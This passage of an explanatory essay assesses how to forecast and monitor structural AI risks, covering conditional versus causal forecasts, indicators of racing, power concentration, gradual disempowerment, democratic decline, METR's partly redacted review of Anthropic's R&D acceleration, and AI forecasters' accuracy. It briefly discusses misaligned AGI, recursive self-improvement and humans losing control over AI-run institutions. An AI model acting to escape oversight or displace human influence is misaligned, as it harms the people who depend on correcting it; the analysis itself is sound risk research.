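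The questions about arms races and failing institutions scored very low with both groups. These scores concern extinction, so they don't show how useful the questions are for forecasting structural risk. A question about an event that made a stable dictatorship much more likely would score close to zero if the event didn't also make extinction more likely. Measuring that usefulness would require a new tree with a structural harm as its final outcome.

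Both questions also combined very different events, so a forecaster who learned only that the answer was "yes" would not know which had happened. The arms race question would resolve as "yes" either if the United States and China both spent heavily on AI, cooperated little in research and had roughly equal economies, or if private investment was very high and no company dominated. The question about institutions would resolve as "yes" if American charitable giving collapsed, corruption rose sharply in the United States or Europe, or autocracy spread dramatically worldwide.

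Answers can also widen disagreements. If no capable and aligned AGI existed by 2070, experts would on average multiply their estimated probability of extinction by 1.5, presumably because they would suspect a misaligned one existed. Superforecasters would multiply theirs by 0.8, perhaps because they would conclude that nobody had built AGI.

These scores measure how much people *expect* to change their minds, and nobody has yet checked whether they would. Two of the superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk between a 2023 survey and a 2024 follow-up, a bigger change than most of the listed events were expected to cause. A question can also score well even if it would move someone's estimate in the wrong direction. The method identifies what forecasters think is worth watching, which helps in choosing indicators to track over many years, but it cannot show that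 their forecasts are accurate.

### A test case: faster AI research

*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, used conditional questions to look for the source of a disagreement. It surveyed eight people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI, and ten superforecasters. They estimated the chance that AI progress would become at least three times as fast before 2029. The threshold was a two-year period with as much progress as the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024. The study measured progress by how much more computing power the older methods would have needed to match the newer models.

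The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. The participants then gave new estimates, assuming that AI had passed various tests by 2027.

| Assumption | Effect on forecasts of threefold acceleration |
|---|---|
| AI beats human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month | Superforecasters' median rises to 18%, experts' to 20.5% |
| AI beats human experts on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day | Little effect on either group |
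| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | Experts think acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remain much more sceptical |

Many participants already expected AI to reach the top RE-Bench score by 2027, so assuming it did gave them little new information. Assuming that AI succeeded on month-long projects, by contrast, closed most of the gap between the groups' forecasts, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed theirs.

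The disagreement about society was much harder to resolve. The survey asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The median expert gave each more than an 18% chance, and the median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the superforecasters had started so low that the gap remained.

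Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and they expected AGI to transform energy use. Superforecasters disagreed about what it meant, and thought physical limits and human intervention would prevent extreme effects. A month-long research test might therefore settle much of the argument about the technology but leave most of the one about its consequences unresolved.

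The medians are fragile because there were only 18 participants, who sometimes disagreed by several orders of magnitude. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science. But the pattern matches the 2023 experiment with concerned and sceptical forecasters, who also disagreed mainly about the effects. For structural forecasts, finding early events that show how institutions respond to AI would be more useful than adding another capability test.

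### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal one

In the earlier example of great-power rivalry, catastrophe was more likely when AI progress was rapid, although speed itself did no harm. Forecasts about policies can mislead in the same way. A harm may be less likely with a treaty only because governments sign treaties in circumstances that already make the harm less likely.

Suppose that relations between two rivals have an even chance of being good or bad. If they are good, the rivals sign an AI treaty 60% of the time, and if they are bad, they never do. A war over AI has a 5% chance when relations are good and a 25% chance when they are bad, and the treaty itself makes no difference. A perfect forecaster would then give these probabilities:

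- With a treaty, the chance of war is 5%, because relations must be good.
- Without a treaty, it is (0.5 × 25% + 0.2 × 5%) ÷ 0.7, or about 19%, because relations are probably bad.

Both forecasts are correct, even though the treaty prevents no wars. Good relations account for the 14-point difference, so it would be a mistake to read it as the treaty's effect.

The error can also be in the opposite direction. Karger and colleagues point out that governments were more likely to mandate masks when many people were dying. A forecaster who was sure that masks saved lives could therefore predict *more* deaths with a mandate than without one.

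One solution has been to ask forecasters to imagine the policy taking effect immediately, with everything else unchanged. This stops them from using the policy as evidence about what led to it. The method works better for mask policies than for treaties, because a treaty's effect depends on relations between the governments that sign it, and forecasters must assume those relations are unchanged. If two hostile governments signed a treaty tomorrow, they might not keep it.

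FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* raises the same problem for a policymaker who is deciding whether to back a pause in training advanced AI. FutureSearch, which sells AI-generated forecasts, limits its causal forecasts to cases where one person makes the decision, the forecaster knows the full context, and the decision comes soon and is hard to reverse. Under those conditions, the choice reveals little that the forecaster doesn't already know. An arms-control treaty fails at least the first condition because two governments must sign it.

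A forecaster can also compare only cases that are otherwise alike. In the example, among worlds with good relations, the chance of war is 5% with or without a treaty. Alexander (2026) suggests in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters could match cases on many circumstances at once. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel to assess but not for a computer. The comparison would still mislead if the forecaster left out something important, such as a secret promise between the two leaders.

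### Replaying history in a game

It is hard to check whether anyone makes good causal forecasts, because a country either signs a treaty or doesn't, and we never see what would have happened otherwise. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is addressing this problem by using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, in which players build up rival societies. Researchers can reload a saved game, change only one thing and play on from the same point as often as they like.

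To test forecasts in the treaty example, researchers would save a game before relations between two players had become good or bad. They would then let the computer players make their own choices in 1,000 runs. War might break out in about 5% of the runs with a treaty and 19% of those without. Next, the researchers would impose the treaty in 1,000 runs and forbid it in another 1,000. If war broke out in about 15% of both sets, the treaty had no effect. With that many runs, chance alone would seldom produce a difference of more than about 3 percentage points. A good forecaster should then predict the 14-point difference when asked the conditional question and no difference when asked the causal one.

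The institute's immediate aim is to measure how well AI systems distinguish ordinary, conditional and causal questions. Alexander accepts that a game is easier to forecast than the real world, but thinks the differences in accuracy between the three kinds of question could be similar in both. That is plausible where the differences come from mistakes in reasoning, such as treating a treaty as the cause of the good relations that produced it.

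Forecasts about the strategy game Freeciv are a less plausible guide to mistakes about how the world works than to other kinds of mistakes. Freeciv has fixed rules that a forecaster can learn from thousands of games, whereas analysts still disagree about whether the AI race is a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma. Freeciv's computer players also don't read forecasts of their own behaviour and change course, as governments can.

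## Which measurements could warn of structural risk?

An indicator is a quantity that analysts can measure repeatedly, and whose changes should show whether a later harm is becoming more likely. A conditional question, by contrast, is about a single event, such as whether AI will pass a certain research test by 2027. No measurement of structural risk from AI is as good as the indicator governments have for nuclear weapons, which is a country's stock of highly enriched uranium. Nobody can build a uranium bomb without it, inspectors can weigh it, and it exists before the first test explosion.

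A useful indicator needs:

- a causal link to the harm, because a quantity that merely rose alongside the danger in the past may stop doing so;
- reliable data, which somebody collects in the same way each year and publishes even when the news is bad;
- movement before the harm, early enough for people to act;
- a known false-alarm rate, so that users can tell how seriously to take a warning;
- resistance to gaming, which means that nobody can easily change the number without changing the danger.

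Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. If a law required 30 days of safety testing before a release, a company could game the requirement by beginning the tests on an early version of the model and changing the model on day 29.

### Foretell: from scenarios to numbers

In 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, tried to choose indicators for the politics of AI systematically. Its pilot project, Foretell, was a website with about 1,000 registered forecasters, mainly graduate students. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, describe the method:

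1. They wrote scenarios for 2025 by combining two uncertainties, whether tensions between the United States and China would rise or fall and whether the AI industry would boom or decline. They dropped the combination of lower tensions and a declining industry as unlikely, which left three scenarios.
2. They broke each scenario down into drivers, such as rising tensions or more military spending on AI research.
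3. They chose measurable quantities for each driver. For tensions these were trade between the two countries, American visas for Chinese people of extraordinary ability, Americans' opinions of China, and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace.
4. They extended each quantity's past trend with a standard statistical method, and asked the crowd to forecast the same quantity.
5. They calculated how far the crowd's forecast departed from the trend, and averaged the results for each driver.

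They divide each departure by the width of the trend projection's 95% confidence interval, so that measures in dollars can be compared with measures in visas. Trade in 2019 was $109 billion below the projection and the interval was $71 billion wide, so the departure was 1.5. For 2021 the crowd forecast a bigger shortfall of $142 billion, but the series had become more erratic by then and the interval was $156 billion wide, so the departure was only 0.9. Departures on the four measures of tension averaged 0.6, and the crowd's forecasts favoured the two scenarios with rising tensions.

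CSET scored the first 16 quantities to resolve in March 2021. For trade in 2020 the trend pointed to $635 billion, the crowd forecast $510 billion, and the actual figure was $560 billion. Across all 16, the crowd's average error was 0.28 of a confidence interval, compared with 0.54 for the trend. The crowd was closer on nine quantities, the trend was closer on two, and the other five were near ties. The crowd keeps its lead, at 0.28 to 0.47, even without its greatest success, a surge in software jobs that allowed remote work. However, 16 is a small number, and some questions stayed open during the period they were about, so forecasters could have seen part of the answer. (CSET checked earlier forecasts on the most doubtful questions and found that this made no material difference.)

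The scores show that a crowd can improve on a trend line, but not that trade or visa figures can indicate which scenario is coming. By 2025 the AI industry was booming and the two countries were in a tariff war. This fits one of the two scenarios the crowd favoured, but a single outcome is weak evidence.

Page and colleagues hoped that a bigger version would continually monitor dozens of quantities and alert officials when their assumptions needed review. CSET reports that in January 2022 Foretell became part of INFER, a forecasting programme run for the US government by a University of Maryland laboratory and the company Cultivate Labs. Foretell's old posts are now on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's website.

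### Races between developers

A race between AI companies should shorten the time between releases, which can be measured from public release dates. Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash on 21 July 2026, 3.7 Flash 23 days later on 13 August, and 3.8 Flash 20 days after that on 2 September, according to Vellum's *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained*. Google then released four Gemini 4 models by the end of November.

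Short intervals between releases can have explanations besides competition. A company may be splitting the same amount of progress into smaller updates. AI may also be speeding up the work, which is how Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, partly explains the faster schedule in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In that case, even a developer with no rivals would release models more often. Release dates also don't cover models that a company only uses internally.

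The time spent on safety testing has a closer causal link to the harm, since cutting it is one of the main ways a race could make AI more dangerous, but the data are much worse. The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that one tester had six months with GPT-4 before its launch in 2023, while some testers of the later model o3 had less than a week. These are a few people's accounts of one company. There is also no agreed rule about when testing begins, so a company that spent 60 days on early versions and five on the final one could report either 65 days or five. Days are also becoming a poor unit, because AI agents can now run many tests at once.

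Two better measures would be the time between finishing a model and releasing it, and how often test results delay a release. If companies never delay a release, either their models are very safe or the tests have no influence. A third is the share of computing power that goes to safety research. METR planned to check this share in its autumn 2026 investigation of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached any conclusion on it.

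### Concentration of power

Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the companies in a market. If four companies have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the world's AI computing power, the index is

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 3,000

Four companies with equal market shares would give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a monopoly would give 10,000. Both exceed 1,800, the level above which a market is highly concentrated under the 2023 US merger guidelines. But regulators chose that threshold with mergers and prices in mind, and nobody knows what level would endanger a democracy.

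The data have large gaps. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled data on 500 systems and found that companies' share of the computing power had risen from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, but they estimated that their data covered only 10 to 20% of the world's total. Revenue figures are incomplete too. Todd's chart of frontier companies' revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* leaves out Google's Gemini. Such an omission can change the index a lot. If the company with the 20% share were missing from the example above, the other three would appear to have 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%, and the index would rise from 3,000 to about 4,060.

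A falling index can also be falsely reassuring. According to Todd, OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If these were the only two companies, and one began with 80% of revenue and grew 3.5-fold a year while the other began with 20% and grew tenfold, the index would fall at first, then rise as the second company took most of the revenue.

| Year | Slower company | Faster company | Index |
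|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 6,800 |
| 1 | 58% | 42% | 5,139 |
| 2 | 33% | 67% | 5,586 |
| 3 | 15% | 85% | 7,500 |

After a year the market looks much more competitive, but only because one company is overtaking the other. An analyst should therefore watch growth rates as well as market shares.

The index also treats companies as independent when they may not be. Google competes with Anthropic but owns part of it and sells it computing power. If two of four equal companies always acted together, the effective index would be 50² + 25² + 25² = 3,750 instead of 2,500. All four might also depend on one chipmaker, or one government might be able to give orders to all of them. Nor do market shares measure political power. A company with 15% of revenue and control of a country's military AI could be more dangerous than one with 60% of the market for office assistants.

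### Loss of human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how people could lose influence without a coup or a machine rebellion. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they depended on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture survives only if people pass it on. Votes and consumer choices matter too, but they are easier to defend when those in power depend on the public's cooperation.

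AI could remove that dependence one task at a time. Each replacement would make sense to the company or ministry that made it, and competitors would have to follow. The systems would also affect one another. For example, companies that no longer employ many people could use their wealth to lobby for laws that suit them. People might not notice the change until they could no longer reverse it.

If this is right, we need to measure how much institutions still depend on people, which is different from how much people use AI. AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, but that figure measures use. An accountant who spends all day checking AI's sums may still be indispensable.

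One measure of dependence is labour's share of national income, which statistical offices already publish. It has a plausible causal link to the harm, but it moves for many other reasons. The American share fell in the 2000s, well before AI could have had much effect on it, so treating the fall as a warning would have raised a false alarm. National accounts also don't list AI separately, so when a company replaces a clerk with software, it takes further work to find out how much of the clerk's former wages went to AI rather than to profit or other suppliers.

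The sources of a government's tax revenue bear more directly on politics. Personal income taxes and social security contributions supply about half of all tax revenue in the rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. A government that got most of its money from a few AI companies would have less reason to care whether its citizens were prosperous. Political scientists have long made a similar argument about oil states, though they dispute how strong the effect is. A rise in the share of revenue from AI companies could also be a false alarm, because a government might tax them heavily to pay every citizen an income.

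Decisions are the hardest part to measure. An obvious candidate is how often officials overrule an AI system's recommendations, but a fall from 20% to 2% in a welfare office could mean either that the system has improved or that the officials have stopped checking it. The office could find out which by planting recommendations it knows are wrong, much as airports test X-ray screeners with fake images of weapons. If officials caught 90% of the planted errors last year and 30% this year, their oversight has weakened, however good the system is. Governments don't routinely publish figures like these. An office that knew the test was coming could also prepare for it, so someone outside the office would have to plant the errors.

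### Authoritarian drift

Three organisations regularly rate most of the world's democracies. The Economist Intelligence Unit scores countries from 0 to 10 and classes those at 4 or below as authoritarian. Freedom House rates political rights and civil liberties. V-Dem, a research project based in Sweden, combines the judgements of thousands of experts and publishes separate scores for elections, courts, the media and much else.

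These ratings mostly record democratic decline after it has happened, so the overall scores are better suited to resolving forecasts than to giving early warning. Some of V-Dem's components may fall earlier. For example, if governments usually weaken the courts before they rig elections, a fall in judicial independence could be a warning. But experts' judgements may reflect the general mood as well as the facts. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng examined more objective measures, such as how often incumbents lose elections. They found little evidence of a worldwide decline over the previous decade, even though expert ratings had fallen. Defenders of the ratings reply that a modern autocrat can undermine a democracy while holding elections that look competitive.

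As with the model of political instability, most alarms will be false because the harm is rare. Suppose an alarm for democratic breakdown catches 80% of real cases, and also goes off in 10% of the country-years in which nothing happens. Over 100 country-years with three breakdowns, it will give

- 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 true alarms on average;
- 97 × 0.1 = 9.7 false alarms.

Only 2.4 of the 12.1 alarms, or about one in five, are true.

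Requiring two alarms before acting would reduce false alarms but miss more breakdowns. If a second indicator were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, both would go off in 1.92 of the real cases and 0.97 of the others, so about two thirds of the double alarms would be true. The pair would miss 36% of breakdowns, compared with 20% for one indicator. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because two sets of ratings may draw on the same experts reading the same newspapers. If the second indicator repeated half of the first one's false alarms, only about 28% of the double alarms would be true.

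### Rivalry between great powers

Export controls are well documented, but it isn't clear whether tightening or loosening them should count as a warning. Tighter American controls on chips suggest more hostility, while looser ones suggest less but may help China catch up. In the game that Roussel and colleagues built, closely matched states typically race, so the friendlier policy could be more dangerous. An analyst who simply counted each new restriction as a sign of rivalry would miss this possibility.

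The gap in capability is more directly relevant to that game. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into an index, estimated that Chinese models released since 2023 had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Such an estimate can only cover models that outsiders can test. If American companies kept their best systems private for three months longer than Chinese companies did, a measured gap of seven months would really be ten. Each government also acts on its own belief about the gap, which may be based on secret information or bad advice.

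Analysts would need a model to interpret even a perfect measurement of the gap, because both narrow and wide gaps can lead to racing. The gap is still worth tracking, since a rapid change in either direction would be a sign that the two governments may soon reconsider their policies.

Talks between governments are easy to count, but they are also easy to fake, since two governments can hold a dialogue every quarter without agreeing on anything. Danger also sometimes causes talks. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to nuclear war. Practical results would be a better sign than meetings, such as a shared definition of a serious incident, a notification that one side actually sends, or an inspection that it allows. These happen too seldom to make a statistical series, but they are harder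 to fake because they require a government to give something up.

### Evidence inside the companies

The speed of AI research is relevant to several of these mechanisms. If AI helps the leading company most, that company may pull further ahead, and governments will have less time to respond. A few companies hold most of the evidence about the speed of research, and they have commercial reasons to keep it secret.

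METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, headcount and the computing power used for training. METR accepted no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Its estimate that progress had roughly doubled in speed applies to well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline.

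Much of the public evidence for this comes from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. Bot Mutiny reports that scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested this might be because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

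An indicator also depends on which models it includes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The steady acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are added. An indicator built from public releases could therefore have missed what METR found.

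Most of METR's best evidence is missing from the public report, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says Anthropic's stated reason was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable concern, because publishing a company's best methods could intensify the race that the measurements are meant to track. But the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgement. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

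Anthropic's earlier statements show how much can depend on wording. In August, it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. In that version, Anthropic added that the true figure could plausibly be higher, though it considered its estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

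The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, judged from the published report that Anthropic had crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. When an estimate could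 be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, people can reasonably disagree about whether a company has crossed a threshold at two, and it is better if the company doesn't decide alone.

Staff surveys cannot replace such data. Anthropic used one in a risk report in February, and METR (2026) found that the results gave little information about the overall level of risk. It criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. Today's tools are far better, but there is no reason to think that people have become better at estimating the effect.

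Google DeepMind gave a different account of its own progress. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded in October that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and that some parts of the work were becoming automated while people remained involved. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026), AI wrote most of DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. In the interview published on 29 November, however, Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities.

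The two DeepMind statements can both be true if AI's help increased in the weeks between them, or if it made up for something else that had slowed. "Major factor" is also a much looser claim than "no significant end-to-end acceleration". DeepMind's report doesn't contradict METR's either, since the two companies may be progressing at different speeds. We can't tell, because the reports use different indices and no outsider has applied one method to both companies. Even shared data might not end the disagreement. Toner, Beers and colleagues report in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers see the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of older software tools.

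### Can the indicators be combined?

Officials would like a single number for structural risk, but an average of the indicators would depend heavily on which ones the analyst included and how much weight each one got. Foretell's data provide an example. Page and colleagues gave a departure from trend for each driver, and said whether a rise or a fall pointed towards each scenario. They did not average the drivers into a score for each scenario because they thought this would magnify the errors without adding enough insight, and calculating the scores with equal weights shows that they were right.

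| Scenario for 2025 | Average of all drivers | Without remote work |
|---|---|---|
| Tensions fall, AI industry booms | 0.86 | −0.23 |
| Tensions rise, AI industry booms | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Tensions rise, AI industry declines | −0.86 | 0.23 |

With every driver included, the scenario in which tensions between China and America fall ranks first by a wide margin, although the crowd expected tensions to rise. The same scenario ranks last if one driver is removed, the share of software jobs that allowed remote work, which the crowd expected to depart from its trend by 5.2 confidence intervals during the COVID-19 pandemic. Remote work counted in favour of that scenario but had no particular connection with relations between the two countries.

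Milder choices of weights also change the result. Page and colleagues' score for tensions rises from 0.6 to 0.8 if trade makes up half of the score and airspace incursions a tenth. A government that wanted to look safe could pick its weights after seeing the data. Publishing the indicators separately avoids this and lets readers see whether a warning comes from chips, courts or company secrets.

### Has anyone validated an indicator?

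Validating an indicator properly requires comparing its past movements with past harms. Analysts have done this for models of civil war, where there are many past cases. Nobody has done it for an indicator of structural risk from AI, because there is not yet an agreed set of cases in which AI caused structural harm.

Without any cases of structural harm, we can measure how often an indicator gives a false alarm, but not what share of real harms it would catch. The first few cases would not help much. Even if an indicator gave warning of all of the first three, its true hit rate could be as low as 37%, since an indicator with that rate would catch all three about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

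Analysts can already test whether one step in a proposed causal chain leads to the next. For example, if rivalry makes companies careless, a developer whose lead has just shrunk should spend less time testing its next model. With dozens of major releases a year, a few years of records might be enough to see whether this happens, provided that companies reported when they finished each model. Analysts could use METR's time horizon to measure the lead. A positive result would support only this one link, and researchers would still have to show that shorter testing leads to large-scale harm.

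## Do AI forecasters lift the limits?

AI systems could keep forecasts on hundreds of linked questions about AI, companies and governments up to date, which no panel of experts could do. By mid-2026, the best of these systems were about as accurate as skilled people on ordinary forecasting questions. But questions about structural risks are longer-range, often conditional and harder to define.

### How an AI forecasting system works

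Most AI forecasters are general-purpose language models inside a "scaffold", which Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes as a program that guides the model through a long research process. The company Cassi AI described its scaffold to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*:

1. The system splits the question into smaller ones and writes search queries for them.
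2. It retrieves recent documents and discards those that are irrelevant or out of date.
3. Several different models each make a forecast.
4. Another model reviews their reasoning and produces a final probability.
5. If the question comes from a prediction market and the forecast is far from the market's price, a model reviews the forecast and may adjust it.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 36 cents for a contract that pays $1 implies a probability of about 36%.

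A simpler method can work nearly as well. xAI gave its Grok model search and programming tools, ran it eight times on each question and averaged the answers. This method tied with Cassi's system at the time. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 analyses by Metaculus, estimates that a good scaffold improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

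Many developers also correct the final probability with Platt scaling. They convert it to log-odds, multiply by one number and add another, choosing both numbers to fit the system's past results. For example, if past forecasts were too close to 50%, the multiplier might be 1.3 and the added number zero, which would turn a forecast of 80% into about 86%. On one set of Metaculus questions, Platt scaling improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016. The method requires a collection of resolved questions, which nobody has for structural harms from AI.

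### The claim of parity

The main comparison between AI systems and superforecasters is ForecastBench, which Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024) introduced and the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Every two weeks it sets 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from regularly updated statistics, such as whether the Philippines would have more riots in a certain 30 days than in an average 30 days of the past year. The other half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by a given date.

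In October 2025, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best model had 0.101. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger extrapolated the trend to project that AI would catch up in November 2026. It likely caught up in July, four months early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and that Cassi's was the first AI system to rank above them on market questions.

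The institute tested the hypothesis that each system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. All four values are above 0.05, the threshold below which researchers usually reject equality. But this doesn't prove that the systems match the superforecasters, and 0.14 is compatible with a small human lead. The institute warned that the margins of error overlap substantially, that results could shift as more questions resolve, and that the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation from 2024.

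### A human baseline from 2024

The superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and the latest AI systems have answered none of the same questions. The institute compares them by adjusting each score for the difficulty of the question. For a market question, the difficulty is the market's own Brier score. If the market's forecast was 80% for an event that happened, its score was 0.04, so a forecaster who gave 90% and scored 0.01 gets −0.03 after adjustment. A negative adjusted score means the forecaster did better than the market. For dataset questions, the institute needs a statistical model that links the 2024 forecasters to today's systems through a chain of older systems.

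Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers. The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but its earlier research found that teams beat individuals. *Not So Fast* also questions how much judgement it takes to answer some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. According to Good Judgment, some superforecasters said in LEAP's survey that developers enter many systems every two weeks, so one may eventually beat a fixed human score by luck.

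These objections weaken the claim of parity, but they don't show that people are still ahead. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 and was still gathering forecasts in October, according to Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026). On ForecastBench's current index, always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. Harford reports scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people, all closer to 50 than to 100.

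### How much do they add to the market price?

ForecastBench gives entrants the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. Some models rely heavily on it. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given, and that 26 of its 122 answers matched the price exactly.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reanalysed 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for multiple tests. Even without the correction, 437 entries were clearly worse than the market, which leaves 90 that might have equalled it. The correction matters because chance alone would make about two of those 90 appear to beat the market, and two did: Cassi's system (p = 0.004 before the correction) and the median superforecaster (p =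 0.017).

Dominus argues that we can take these two results at face value because other people had already singled out both forecasters. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the institute recruited before anyone knew their scores. But the institute singled out Cassi's system *because* it had done so well on market questions, so its p-value is too flattering. The test is also slightly harsh on everyone, since it compares forecasts with the market price on the day they were due, which was more accurate than the older price that entrants saw. (A system that searches the web might find the newer one.)

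The finding is compatible with parity. Superforecasters also saw the market prices, and neither they nor the best AI system improved on those prices by much. About half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, which left little room for improvement. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the vendor Vaticinus, is less favourable to AI. It finds that superforecasters added at least ten times as much information to the price as frontier models did, though this is based on only one round of human forecasts.

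For structural risk, the more important result is that models did worse without a market price. The institute's own test models, which have no search tools, scored 51.5 on Dominus's version of the index without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Better systems do their own research and would presumably lose less without a price, but a question about who will control AI in 2045 has no active market.

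### Bots against professionals on the same questions

Metaculus runs a fairer test of people against AI. Ten professional forecasters with strong records answer the same questions as the bots in the same season. The professionals can discuss the questions with one another, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the professionals gave it. The table illustrates each season's average score with an example.

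| Season | Average score of the bot team | If professionals gave the actual outcome 50%, bots gave it |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 45% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 46% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 42% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 41% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

Metaculus published the spring result in September in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. The professionals' lead was not statistically significant, and it shrank further over the summer. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, so the data give almost no reason to think that either side was better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, but professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

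The bot team combined the ten bots that had done best on other questions. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding more AI forecasts doesn't help if the extra ones are poor.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting contest. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that one came third in the spring of 2026 and that another was leading the summer Cup on 20 August, with five bots in the top ten. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares these contests to exhibition matches.

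### Does the skill carry over to structural risk?

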